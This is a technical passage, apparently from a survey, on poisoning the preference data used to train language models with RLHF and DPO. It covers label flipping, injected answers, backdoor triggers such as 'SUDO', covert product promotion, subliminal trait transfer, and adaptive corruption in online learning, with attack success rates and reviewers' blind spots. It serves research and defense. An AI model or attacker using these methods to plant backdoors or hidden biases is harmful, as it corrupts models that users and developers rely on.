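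PPO also uses $\beta$ to penalize movement from the reference policy, and at the exact optimum $\beta$ has the same effect as in DPO, so the table applies equally to an ideal reward-model pipeline. A PPO run with a high $\beta$ could look more robust than a DPO run with a low one even if the reward model provided no protection. Raising $\beta$ to defend against poisoning also weakens what the model learns from honest labels, as the second column shows.

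### Tests of DPO and its variants

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, provides the most direct comparison of training methods. Fu, Sharma and colleagues ran the same triggered attack on Llama 2 7B under five training methods, using HH-RLHF. To poison a pair, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and added the sentence "What do you think?" to the prompt.

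The experiments covered DPO and four methods that change its loss. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed rate of random flips. SimPO drops the reference policy and averages each answer's log-probability over its length. SLiC-HF stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is large enough.

The table averages results for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first column of numbers shows how far the model's score fell when the trigger was present, and the second shows how much it changed without the trigger, both compared with a clean model.

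| Method | Fall with trigger | Change without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that IPO was the most resistant to the backdoor, and suggest that it overfits less than DPO. But the model trained with IPO also changed the most on ordinary prompts. In the helpfulness test, its score without the trigger differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO. The other four methods' results are so close that their order may not mean much.

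The base model mattered at least as much as the method. When Fu and colleagues ran similar attacks on 22 models, with DPO alone and a different dataset, the average fall ranged from 13 to 33 points. Comparing DPO in one study with PPO in another is therefore risky if the studies also use different models.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another reason to expect IPO to resist bad labels, namely that a mislabeled pair has only bounded influence. Its formula for the loss on one pair is

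$$\Big(H-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $H$ is the DPO margin divided by $\beta$. This does give the margin a finite target. However, the pull of a mislabeled pair grows without limit as the model disagrees with it more strongly, whereas in DPO the corresponding pull has a maximum. IPO limits how far a consistent set of labels can push the model, not how hard one wrong label can pull.

In the vote between A and B, the best value of $H$ is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ under IPO and $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ under DPO, where $p$ is the share of votes for A. Both are zero at $p=0.5$, so 20 flips still produce a tie. With $\beta=0.1$, making B twice as likely as A takes 27 flips under IPO and 22 under DPO. But DPO with $\beta=0.4$ also takes 27, because near a tie IPO behaves like DPO with four times the $\beta$. Some of IPO's apparent resistance could therefore come from learning less from all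 labels, both correct and flipped.

The ranking of methods can change when the attack has no trigger. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested untargeted flips that were more likely on some pairs than on others. DPO and SimPO lost accuracy fastest as the share of flipped labels rose, while methods designed for noisy labels, including rDPO, held up better. In *PoisonBench*, by contrast, SimPO did slightly better than DPO, and rDPO offered little protection. A correction for random errors may do little against a backdoor because the labels on triggered prompts all agree.

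There is less evidence on KTO, which trains on individual answers marked good or bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it over DPO for noisy labels, but this is general advice rather than a result about flips chosen by an attacker. If a developer converts preference pairs into KTO data by marking each winner good and each loser bad, one flipped pair produces two wrong marks. An attacker who labels answers individually could change just one mark.

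None of these comparisons includes a reward model followed by PPO. RankPoison comes closest to a shared test, having lengthened answers by similar amounts in separate PPO and DPO experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF data. This doesn't suggest that DPO is much easier to poison, at least for this attack. But the groups used different models and settings, and neither looked for the smallest number of flips that would work.

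A better test would use each method to train a model from the same reference policy on the same flipped labels, and compare the models after they had moved equally far from that policy. It would also need an attack designed for each method, because flips chosen by DPO score could exaggerate DPO's weakness relative to PPO. Researchers would have to repeat the test at several poison rates to find where each method's behavior changes.

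## What changed labels can and cannot do compared with added text

A label flipper has to work with the pairs that already exist, while an injector can write new ones. The reach of a label-only attack is the set of policies that training could produce from some relabeling of those pairs:

$$\mathcal{R}_M(D)=\big\{\pi_M(D^S):S\subseteq\{1,\dots,N\}\big\}.$$

As before, $M$ is the training method, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $D^S$ is the dataset with the labels in $S$ flipped. An attack budget further limits what the attacker can do, because it caps the number of flips in $S$.

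### When the features are fixed

In a log-linear policy, each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient. Let $w_i$ be $-1$ if the attacker flips pair $i$ and $1$ otherwise. With the small penalty $\lambda$ used earlier, DPO ends at weights that satisfy

$$\hat\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i\,\sigma(-w_i m_i)\,\Delta_i.$$

Each pair pushes the weights forward or backward along its own feature difference $\Delta_i$. Flipping labels can reverse these pushes and change their size, but it can't add a new direction. This is also true without the penalty if gradient descent starts from the reference policy, because every step is a weighted sum of these feature differences.

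This limits what the policy can learn about two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, whose odds are

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\;e^{(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot[\psi(x,y)-\psi(x,y')]}.$$

If the feature difference between two answers is perpendicular to every $\Delta_i$, no relabeling can change the odds of one against the other. Suppose a model mentions electric cars in 2 percent of its answers about travel, and a quarter of those mentions name Tesla while the rest name its rivals. The dataset contains answers about electric cars but never names a brand. An attacker who multiplies the odds of mentioning electric cars by 50 raises those mentions to about 50 percent of answers, with Tesla named in about 13 percent and its rivals in 38 percent. The attacker can't change Tesla's share of the electric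 car mentions, which stays at a quarter.

However, preference data rarely lacks a direction entirely. A language model has no single feature for "Tesla", and the name affects many features that other words also affect. When there are more answer pairs than features, the feature differences normally span every direction, as Kusaka and colleagues confirmed for the language-model features in their experiments. Fractional labels can then produce any reward that the model can represent, including one that favors a product no answer names. The required labels might look meaningless, and there might be far more of them than an attacker could realistically change.

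### Learning things the answers never mention

*Subliminal learning* occurs when a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels alone could have this effect. One copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote five continuations for each list of numbers, and a second copy served as the judge. The researchers measured how much more likely the judge was to produce each continuation when instructed to love cats. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

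They trained one model with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs and another on the same pairs with every label reversed. They then asked both models, in many different wordings, to choose a favorite animal from a list. On 82 percent of the questions, the model with the original labels gave "cat" a higher probability than the model with reversed labels did. The figure was 96 percent for lions but 52 percent for pandas, which is no better than chance.

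The comparison isolates the effect of the labels well, because both models saw the same text. But the judge's scores determined every label and also which two of the five continuations formed a pair. The effect largely disappeared when the judge was instead asked which of two continuations it preferred, which is the ordinary method. For cats, the figure fell to zero, meaning the effect reversed. A contractor reading lists of numbers couldn't produce these labels by eye, but a labeling vendor with suitable software could.

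A related method doesn't need specially generated answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies a technique by Aden-Ali and others that gives every pair in an ordinary dataset the score

$$w_i=\log\frac{p(y_i^+\mid x_i,s)}{p(y_i^-\mid x_i,s)}-\log\frac{p(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{p(y_i^-\mid x_i)}.$$

Here $y_i^+$ is the preferred answer, $y_i^-$ is the rejected one, and $p$ is a teacher model's probability with or without an instruction $s$, such as one to flatter the user. The score (unrelated to the $w_i$ above) is high if the instruction makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to transmit flattery or malice. According to the paper, Aden-Ali and others had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the instruction but still teach the behavior, even to models of a different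 kind from the teacher.

This attacker discards 97 percent of the data instead of flipping labels. A label-flipping version of the attack would reverse the labels on the pairs with the most negative scores. That should push a model in the same direction, but how well it would work at a low poison rate is an open question.

DPO can also make text more likely when it appears in neither answer. When both answers lose probability, as in the earlier example, other text must gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes cases in which words that mean the opposite of the preferred answer gain probability, even in training on one prompt with one-word answers. Label flips can therefore make a model more likely to produce text that isn't in the dataset, but this doesn't help an attacker much unless they can predict which text will become more likely.

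### What reinforcement learning adds

A poisoned reward model can reward text that no annotator saw, because it scores new answers that the policy generates during training. If it has learned to reward length, it may give a high score to an answer longer than any in the dataset.

*Best-of-N* training makes this process easy to follow. The policy writes $N$ answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the winners before repeating the process. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, used it to study injected text. They wanted a model to mention one of six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in either a positive or a negative way. Google's PaLM 2 model rewrote preferred answers to include the name, and the researchers added three kinds of pair:

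- The new answer beats the originally rejected one.
- The new answer beats a version with the opposite opinion of the name.
- The originally rejected answer beats the version with the opposite opinion.

They added 2,000 pairs to about 44,000 from HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to about 349,000 from SHP, a dataset derived from Reddit. They also used the new answers in supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the policy learns to imitate good answers. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy had 11 billion.

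The poisoned reward models scored the new answer above the original winner 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 67 percent for clean ones. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. An attack counted as successful if mentions of the target kept rising and reached at least 10 percent of answers. After three rounds with 32 answers per prompt, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. In ten of the 12 attacks seeking praise, at least 93 percent of answers praised the target. Criticism was harder to teach, with final rates between 0.6 and 75 percent.

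For refugees on HH-RLHF, favorable mentions rose from 3 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 20, 79 and nearly 100 percent over the three rounds. But the reward model can only amplify what the policy sometimes writes. If the policy mentions a name in 5.3 percent of its answers to a prompt, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of 32 answers contains it, compared with about 2 percent if it mentions the name in 0.06 percent of answers.

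Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker who poisons only the reward model would probably need a policy that already mentions the name more than 5.3 percent of the time. That threshold seems too strict, because although every attack above it succeeded, so did several below it, including the one about refugees. Still, there must be some minimum rate for a training run of fixed length, and it matters more to a label flipper, who can't teach the policy a new phrase by adding it to the data.

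Changed labels can't affect training that doesn't use them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, can use rules instead of a learned reward model, such as checking whether a math answer is correct. Preference flips can't corrupt those rewards, but they can still affect other stages of the same model's training.

### Length and harmful compliance

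Longer answers are well within reach, as RankPoison showed, because the two answers in most preference pairs differ in length.

Flipping labels can also make a model comply with harmful requests if the dataset contains rejected answers that do so, as harmlessness data usually does. The flipped labels only need to make the model more likely to use what it learned in earlier training, not teach it how to carry out the request. The obstacle is the number of labels that must be flipped. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped 25 percent of them.

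In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues tested 22 models by swapping the chosen and rejected answers and adding their usual trigger, "What do you think?", in 5 percent of UltraFeedback. This dataset rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores fell by no more than 12. The difference may come from the data as much as from the models, because a model can learn dishonesty from flipped labels only when one answer in a pair is noticeably less honest than the other.

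### A product that nobody mentions

Praise for a named product is the hardest of these goals for a label flipper, because the name may be missing from the data or too rare to be useful. Fu and colleagues counted "Tesla" 56 times in the preferred answers and 53 times in the rejected answers of 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. An attacker could therefore turn at most 53 rejected answers that mention Tesla into preferred ones, or 0.03 percent of the data.

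Their injection attack used about 4,800 pairs, or 3 percent. They had GPT-4o-mini work one of four terms (Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration) into the preferred answer, added the same trigger to the prompt and trained with DPO. Even injected text didn't work on every model. Averaged over the four terms, mentions rose by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b.

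They also varied the poison rate from 0.01 to 5 percent and found a nearly log-linear relation. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, the fitted line is

$$\ln f=143.37\,r-7.41,$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison rate as a fraction. Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies mentions by about 4.2. Across the six lines they fitted, the factor ranges from 1.8 to 6.2.

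Fu and colleagues' formula suggests that a very small amount of poisoned data has little effect in this attack, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, mentions of Tesla rise only from about 6 to 7 in every 10,000 answers. The 53 available flips would have even less effect if they followed the same formula, though nobody fitted it to flips. The formula must also fail at high rates. For Trump and the same model, it predicts more than one mention per answer at 3 percent, which is impossible because the count includes only the first mention in each answer.

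A label flipper might have more success promoting a product by flipping labels in favor of similar ones. After an attack promoting Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward model preferred the Coca-Cola answer to the original winner 97 percent of the time. When they replaced the name with Pepsi, the model still preferred that answer 86 percent of the time. If the dataset praised Pepsi but never mentioned Coca-Cola, flips in Pepsi's favor would probably help Coca-Cola too. However, the spillover was weaker for most names, and this method would also promote the rival product.

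Training a reward model to favor praise of a name takes more than pairs that mention the name. When the researchers added only pairs in which the new answer beat the rejected one, the reward model learned to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the name, whether they praised or criticized it. On HH-RLHF, it scored an answer with the wrong opinion above the original winner more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who can only flip labels would therefore also need existing pairs that distinguish praise from criticism, which are even rarer than pairs that mention the name.

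Chatbot users may be able to get around the shortage of suitable answers. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) controls only prompts and feedback. Their prompts sometimes lead the model to produce the desired statement, and they reward it whenever it does. A few hundred examples had measurable effects that later appeared in ordinary conversations, even though the training data also contained honest feedback. The attacker never writes an answer but still determines what the answers contain, so this is closer to content injection than to flipping labels in a finished dataset.

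Adding text isn't always more efficient than flipping labels, as the vote between answers A and B showed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* interprets Nika and colleagues' theory as showing that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Adding text has the greatest advantage over flipping on subjects like Coca-Cola, which have few honest labels to outvote.

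### Secret words and ordinary words

In the linear case, changing labels cannot plant a backdoor with a secret trigger if the features that detect the trigger are zero in every pair. This limit may not hold for neural networks, since FLIP planted such a backdoor in an image classifier using labels alone. It is unclear whether this would work with preference labels.

Attacks on preference data normally put the trigger into the prompts. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to create a word that would make a model give harmful answers to any request. They added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and flipped the labels of those pairs, leaving the answers unchanged. This simulates an annotator who writes a prompt and chooses the more harmful of two generated answers.

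They trained Llama 2 reward models and then ran PPO. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer and whether the final policy became harmful when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Poison rate | Reward model, ordinary prompts | Reward model, with trigger | Harmful policy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
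| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only with longer or narrower attacks |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 pairs, was enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher more often than not, but corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data. A higher poison rate widens the reward model's margin in favor of the harmful answer. It also gives PPO more prompts with the trigger, and so more chances to sample a harmful answer and receive a high score for it.

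At a 3 percent poisoning rate, the attack worked if PPO made two passes through the data, though less well than at 5 percent with one pass. It also worked if the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, but then it seldom extended to other kinds of harm. These results depend on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO. With different prompts, the trigger might never appear during reinforcement learning.

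Reinforcement learning also made the backdoor trigger work on unfamiliar requests, which supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not do, even at a poisoning rate of 10 percent.

RankPoison's attack with "How" needed only label flips, and Wang and colleagues' reward model favored the longer answer in 65 percent of pairs with the word and 44 percent without it. The disadvantage of a common word is that honest pairs contain it too. This may explain part of the pattern that Fu and colleagues found when they tried different triggers for their Tesla injection:

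| Added to the prompt | Rise in mentions, Llama-3-8b | Rise in mentions, Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO | 97 points | 99 points |
| energy saving mode | 94 points | 100 points |
| think | 57 points | 88 points |
| What do you think? | 6 points | 65 points |
| please | 7 points | 3 points |

Trigger phrases that were out of place in a conversation usually worked best. A developer who knows only the result for one natural-sounding trigger could badly underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

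Triggers don't have to be exact phrases either. Fu and colleagues poisoned prompts marked with the year 2024 or 2025 and left those marked 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 and 2027 (28 and 32), although neither year appeared in the training prompts.

Later attacks use naturally occurring patterns as triggers. *GREAT* (2025) uses emotional language, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* uses the subject of AI to make a model express a negative view of AI. Such triggers could suit a label flipper, who can look for existing prompts that are angry or about AI. The attacker would still need pairs in which one answer shows the desired behavior.

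### Model size

*PoisonBench* found no consistent relationship between model size and resistance to poisoning. In the injection test, average mentions rose by 8 points for the smallest Qwen-2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), 78 points for the 14-billion version and 54 points for the 32-billion version. The larger of two Yi-1.5 models was slightly more resistant than the smaller.

Swapped labels gave a clearer pattern within the Qwen-2.5 family, where the average drop in score grew with each increase in model size, from 16 to 33 points. This is partly because larger models start from higher scores, but the 14-billion-parameter model also lost a larger share of its clean score than the 0.5-billion model (44 percent compared with 35 percent). Rando and Tramèr compared only models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that both became vulnerable at about the same poison rate.

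### What a reviewer could notice

A reviewer looking at a flipped pair sees only a preference that may seem odd, and an attacker can make it seem less odd by choosing pairs whose answers are close in overall quality. For the attack on helpfulness, Fu and colleagues picked pairs whose answers had nearly the same overall rating, 14.35 and 14.15 on average, but very different helpfulness ratings, 4.34 and 2.43. A reviewer who looked only at overall quality would probably accept either label.

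Adding a trigger to prompts makes flipped labels easier to find. If 5 percent of prompts end in "SUDO", a search for repeated endings would reveal them. A trigger like "What do you think?" would be less noticeable to a reader, but the same search would still find it. Rando and Tramèr note that looking for harmful text wouldn't help, because harmlessness data is supposed to contain it.

Injected answers leave more evidence than changed labels. One of Baumgärtner and colleagues' injected answers is about German bread but ends by recommending Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, which any reader would find strange. They call their answers difficult to detect, though, because the answers scored as very similar to the originals on automated measures of wording and meaning. Counting names would also expose injected answers. Fu and colleagues' attack adds about 4,800 answers mentioning Tesla to a dataset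 in which the name originally appeared 109 times. Their altered answers were also longer, averaging 68 words instead of 50.

Automated quality filtering may catch some swapped pairs. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of the data that scored highest for instruction-following, Llama-3-8b's helpfulness fell by 8 points instead of 48. But training on so much less data could itself have weakened the attack, so this result doesn't show that the filter detected the poisoned pairs.

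Labels chosen from a model's internal probabilities may be the hardest for a person to spot, because neither the text nor the preferences reveal the aim. For example, a reviewer comparing two lists of numbers has no reason to object to either one being marked as preferred. Software may be better at detecting the aim than a reviewer is. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a written instruction matching a dataset's hidden influence. On the selected preference pairs, SALVE recovered instructions that reflected the intended trait.

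A developer with a trusted earlier copy of the data can find any of these changes by comparing the two versions. That doesn't help when the attacker was the original annotator, because no earlier labels exist.

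## Label corruption that adapts during online training

Most of the attacks described so far change a dataset that is complete before training begins. In online preference learning, the current model writes the answers that people compare, and their labels change the model that writes the next answers. Iterative preference learning does this in batches. The model answers a set of prompts, annotators label pairs of answers, and the developer updates the model before the next batch. Corruption is adaptive when an attacker chooses which labels to change at each step based on what the learner has done so far.

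An attacker targeting a fixed dataset can plan every flip at once. The methods in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* add up the effects of flips before training starts, which is possible only because all the pairs already exist. In online training, the pairs available to flip in the third round depend on the model that the first two rounds produced.

Theorists call an attacker a strong adversary if they see the pair the learner chose and its honest label before deciding whether to flip that label. A weak adversary has to commit without knowing which pair the learner will choose. A dishonest annotator is a strong adversary for the pairs they label, while someone who installs malware that reverses a preset share of submissions is closer to a weak one. *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) points out that an attacker who corrupts results in advance often wastes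 effort on pairs the learner never compares. The paper studies attackers who see and corrupt only the label of the chosen pair.

### Twenty flips over three rounds

Suppose a model answers every prompt in one of two styles, A or B, and at first uses each half the time. In every round it writes two answers to each of 200 prompts. A pair affects the model's choice of style only if it is mixed, with one answer in each style. Honest annotators prefer A in 70 percent of mixed pairs. The developer trains with DPO to its exact optimum, with $\beta=1$, and uses the resulting model as the reference policy for the next round. Each round then multiplies the odds of A over B by the ratio of A's votes to B's.

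In the first round, about 100 pairs are mixed and A wins 70 to 30, so the model's share of A answers rises to 70 percent. An attacker can flip 20 labels in total and sees each pair before deciding whether to flip its label. The table shows the share of A answers after each round, depending on when the attacker uses those flips.

| Flips used in | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
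| No round | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| Round 1 | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| Round 2 | 70% | 67% | 82% |
| Round 3 | 70% | 84% | 72% |

Twenty flips in round 1 produce a tie, so the model doesn't change. Unflipped labels then move it toward A as before, so the attack only delays training by one round.

The attack works better if the attacker waits until round 3. By then the model mostly writes A, so only about 52 pairs are mixed, and A would win 37 of them. Flipping 20 of those wins gives B a clear majority, and no later round can undo the damage. An attacker who had to pick 20 of the 200 labels in round 3 without seeing the pairs would achieve almost nothing, because about 15 of the flips would fall on pairs with two answers in the same style, and one or two of the rest would help A. The model would end up at 91 percent.

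A successful attack also becomes easier to maintain as mixed pairs become scarce. When the model uses both styles equally, the attacker must flip 20 labels a round to stop honest labels from pulling it back toward A. If it writes A only 10 percent of the time, 36 pairs are mixed and about 7 flips are enough. If it stops writing A, honest annotators can no longer choose A, and the model can't recover.

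The advantage of waiting depends on how the developer trains the model. In this example, every round has the same weight, however few mixed pairs it contains. A developer could instead pool the labels from all rounds so far and retrain the original model on them each round. Without an attack, A would then stay at 70 percent. Twenty flips would lower it to 63.2 percent by the end if the attacker used them in round 1, and to 62.5 percent if the attacker used them in round 3. Pooling therefore removes most of the benefit of waiting, but it also makes early damage fade more slowly.

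### Regret under a corruption budget

The theory of online corruption comes mainly from dueling bandits, a model of repeated choice with pairwise feedback. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks two of $K$ items and finds out which one wins. Assume that one item beats every other item more than half the time, and let $\gamma_i$ be the amount by which its chance of beating item $i$ exceeds one half. The learner's regret is the total cost of choosing worse items,

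$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\big(\gamma_{a_t}+\gamma_{b_t}\big),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the items compared in round $t$. A round costs nothing if the learner compares the best item with itself. Without corruption, the lowest achievable regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

A few early flips can do lasting damage to an algorithm that permanently discards items. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) describes a simple algorithm of this kind, which compares the remaining items in turn. It drops an item once its win rate against some rival, plus a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(Kt/\delta)/n}$, falls below one half. Here $K$ is the number of items, $t$ is the current round, $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of error and $n$ is the number of times the two items have been compared. With ten items and $\delta=0.01$, an item that loses every comparison with one rival is dropped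 after about 60 such losses.

If the best item should win 60 percent of comparisons with its closest rival, an attacker can make the learner drop it by flipping about 36 labels. The learner never tries that item again, so its regret grows by at least 0.1 in every later round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) describes the same weakness in ordinary bandits, where the learner sees a score for one item instead of a comparison.

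Robust algorithms are designed so that regret rises gradually with the corruption budget $C$, the number of labels the attacker can flip over the whole run. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) proved that, for ordinary bandits, the performance of any algorithm that is optimal without corruption must get worse at least linearly as corruption increases.

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, brought the budget to dueling bandits with an algorithm called WIWR, which doesn't need to know $C$. Saha and Gaillard improved its guarantee with Versatile-DB. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, then developed RCDB for a strong adversary and compared the three bounds:

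| Algorithm | Attacker sees the chosen pair first | Regret, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| WIWR | No | $K^2C/\gamma_{\min}+\sum_i K^2/\gamma_i^2$ |
| Versatile-DB | No | $C+\sum_i 1/\gamma_i+\sqrt K$ |
| RCDB | Yes | $(d\sqrt T+dC)/\kappa$ |

The sums run over all items except the best, and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With ten items and every gap equal to 0.1, each flip adds 1,000 to the first bound and 1 to the second. The terms without $C$ are 90,000 in the first bound and about 93 in the second. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, so the algorithms' actual performance may differ much less.

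Versatile-DB runs two copies of an algorithm for ordinary bandits, one choosing the left item and the other the right. After each comparison, the copy whose item lost receives a penalty. Saha and Gaillard proved that the expected regret of the pair is the average of the two copies' regrets. Each copy's penalties depend on the other copy's changing choices, so Saha and Gaillard had to use an algorithm that works when penalties don't follow a fixed pattern. This property also protects Versatile-DB against corrupted labels.

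RCDB deals with a setting closer to language models. Each round brings a new context, such as a prompt, and an answer's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The algorithm fits these weights by logistic regression, but gives comparison $i$ a reduced weight

$$w_i=\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\Delta_i^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}\Delta_i}}\Big\}.$$

As before, $\Delta_i$ is the feature difference between the two answers. $\Sigma_i$ summarizes earlier comparisons, so the square root is large for a pair unlike those the learner has seen. A false label on such a pair could move the estimate a long way, and the cap $\alpha$ limits that effect. Di and colleagues set $\alpha$ in proportion to $\sqrt d/C$, so all $C$ flips together add no more uncertainty than ordinary noise does. The algorithm still compares unfamiliar answers often enough to learn about them.

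$\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into win probabilities. The logistic function is flattest when one answer is far better than the other, so $\kappa$ falls from about 0.1 when rewards range from −1 to 1 to about 0.00005 when they range from −5 to 5. Di and colleagues developed a second algorithm that removes $\kappa$ from the term that grows with $\sqrt T$. $\kappa$ remains in the term with $C$ because a strong adversary can wait for a pair with a large reward gap and make the worse answer win. Upsets like this also had the most influence on which model ranked first in Chatbot Arena.

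RCDB's bound is optimal up to logarithms for general functions of this kind, but it is informative only at very small poison rates. Ignoring constants, once the poison rate passes $1/d$, $dC$ exceeds the number of rounds $T$, and the bound no longer rules out a bad choice in every round. This threshold is 0.26 percent for 384 features and 0.024 percent for 4,096, both well below the roughly 3 percent that RankPoison, the attack that lengthens answers, needed.

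A developer also doesn't know $C$ in advance. Di and colleagues handle this by choosing a tolerance for the number of flipped labels. If the attacker flips fewer labels than that, the guarantee holds with the tolerance in place of $C$. Otherwise, there is no useful guarantee. A tolerance of about $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 flips in a million comparisons, barely affects performance when there is no attack. They cite a proof by He and others that no algorithm can do much better against a strong adversary without performing worse on clean data.

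*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) finds a similar tradeoff for an algorithm that learns in small steps instead of choosing from a list. A setting $a$ between 0 and 1/4 controls how cautious the algorithm is. Even with uncorrupted labels, its regret over $T$ rounds can be as high as order $T^{1-a}$. For a million rounds, $T^{1-a}$ is about 32,000 at $a=0.25$ and 250,000 at $a=0.1$.

*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) sets no corruption budget and lets an adversary choose the win probabilities in every round. The best possible regret is then of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. But this regret is measured against the item with the best average record under those probabilities, so an attacker who controls them also controls which item counts as best.

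Regret has another limitation as a measure of attacks on language models: it adds up losses during training, while developers care most about the final model. An attacker who waits until the last round can seriously damage that model while adding little to the regret.

### Adding false votes during collection

Ma and colleagues' 2024 attack on rankings is adaptive in a more limited way. The attacker watches comparisons arrive and inserts false ones, but can't change those already recorded and doesn't know which will come next. The ranker runs HodgeRank or Rank Centrality after collection ends. Unlike a learner that chooses its own comparisons, the source of the original comparisons doesn't respond to what the attacker has added.

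At each step, the attacker estimates the ranking from the comparisons seen so far, then either adds the comparison that looks most damaging or stops if the outcome is certain enough. This decision rule minimizes an expected loss with two parts. The first is the distance from the attacker's desired ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. The second is a penalty for generating more comparisons.

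Ma and colleagues consider two levels of attacker knowledge. If the attacker has complete knowledge of the data so far, its policy becomes optimal as the number of comparisons grows. An attacker with incomplete knowledge replaces the usual maximum likelihood estimate of the scores with one that guards against the worst case among plausible data sources. The attacker's choices are then more conservative but less likely to fail because of a wrong estimate.

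A ranker might keep only a random sample of the incoming votes. Ma and colleagues analyze Bernoulli sampling, which keeps each vote with a fixed probability, and reservoir sampling, which maintains a random sample of fixed size. Neither filters out false votes. If 5 percent of the incoming votes are false, about 5 percent of the sample will be too. In reservoir sampling, early and late votes have the same chance of being in the final sample, so waiting doesn't help an attacker's votes avoid deletion.

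In experiments on simulated and real comparison data, the attack could put a chosen candidate first under both ranking methods. Earlier attacks that rewrite a finished set of votes didn't work in this setting. The tests didn't involve a language model, and the attacker added votes instead of flipping them. The closest case for preference data is fake accounts that submit comparisons while a developer is still collecting them.

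### Forcing a target policy in online RLHF

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, designed an attack that makes an online learner adopt a chosen target policy. Their victim uses Preference-to-Reward, or P2R, an existing method that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm work with comparisons instead of numerical rewards. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions), P2R does the following:

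1. It checks whether earlier comparisons already determine the reward closely enough.
2. If not, it asks people to compare the trajectory $m$ times with a fixed reference trajectory.
3. It converts the share of wins into an estimated reward and passes this to the learning algorithm.

The attacker intercepts the labels and changes only those for trajectories that don't follow the target policy, replacing each with a random label drawn as if the trajectory had a reward of zero. The target policy then appears to have the highest reward, even if its true reward is poor. As the learner adopts the target policy, it produces fewer other trajectories, so the attacker has fewer labels to corrupt.

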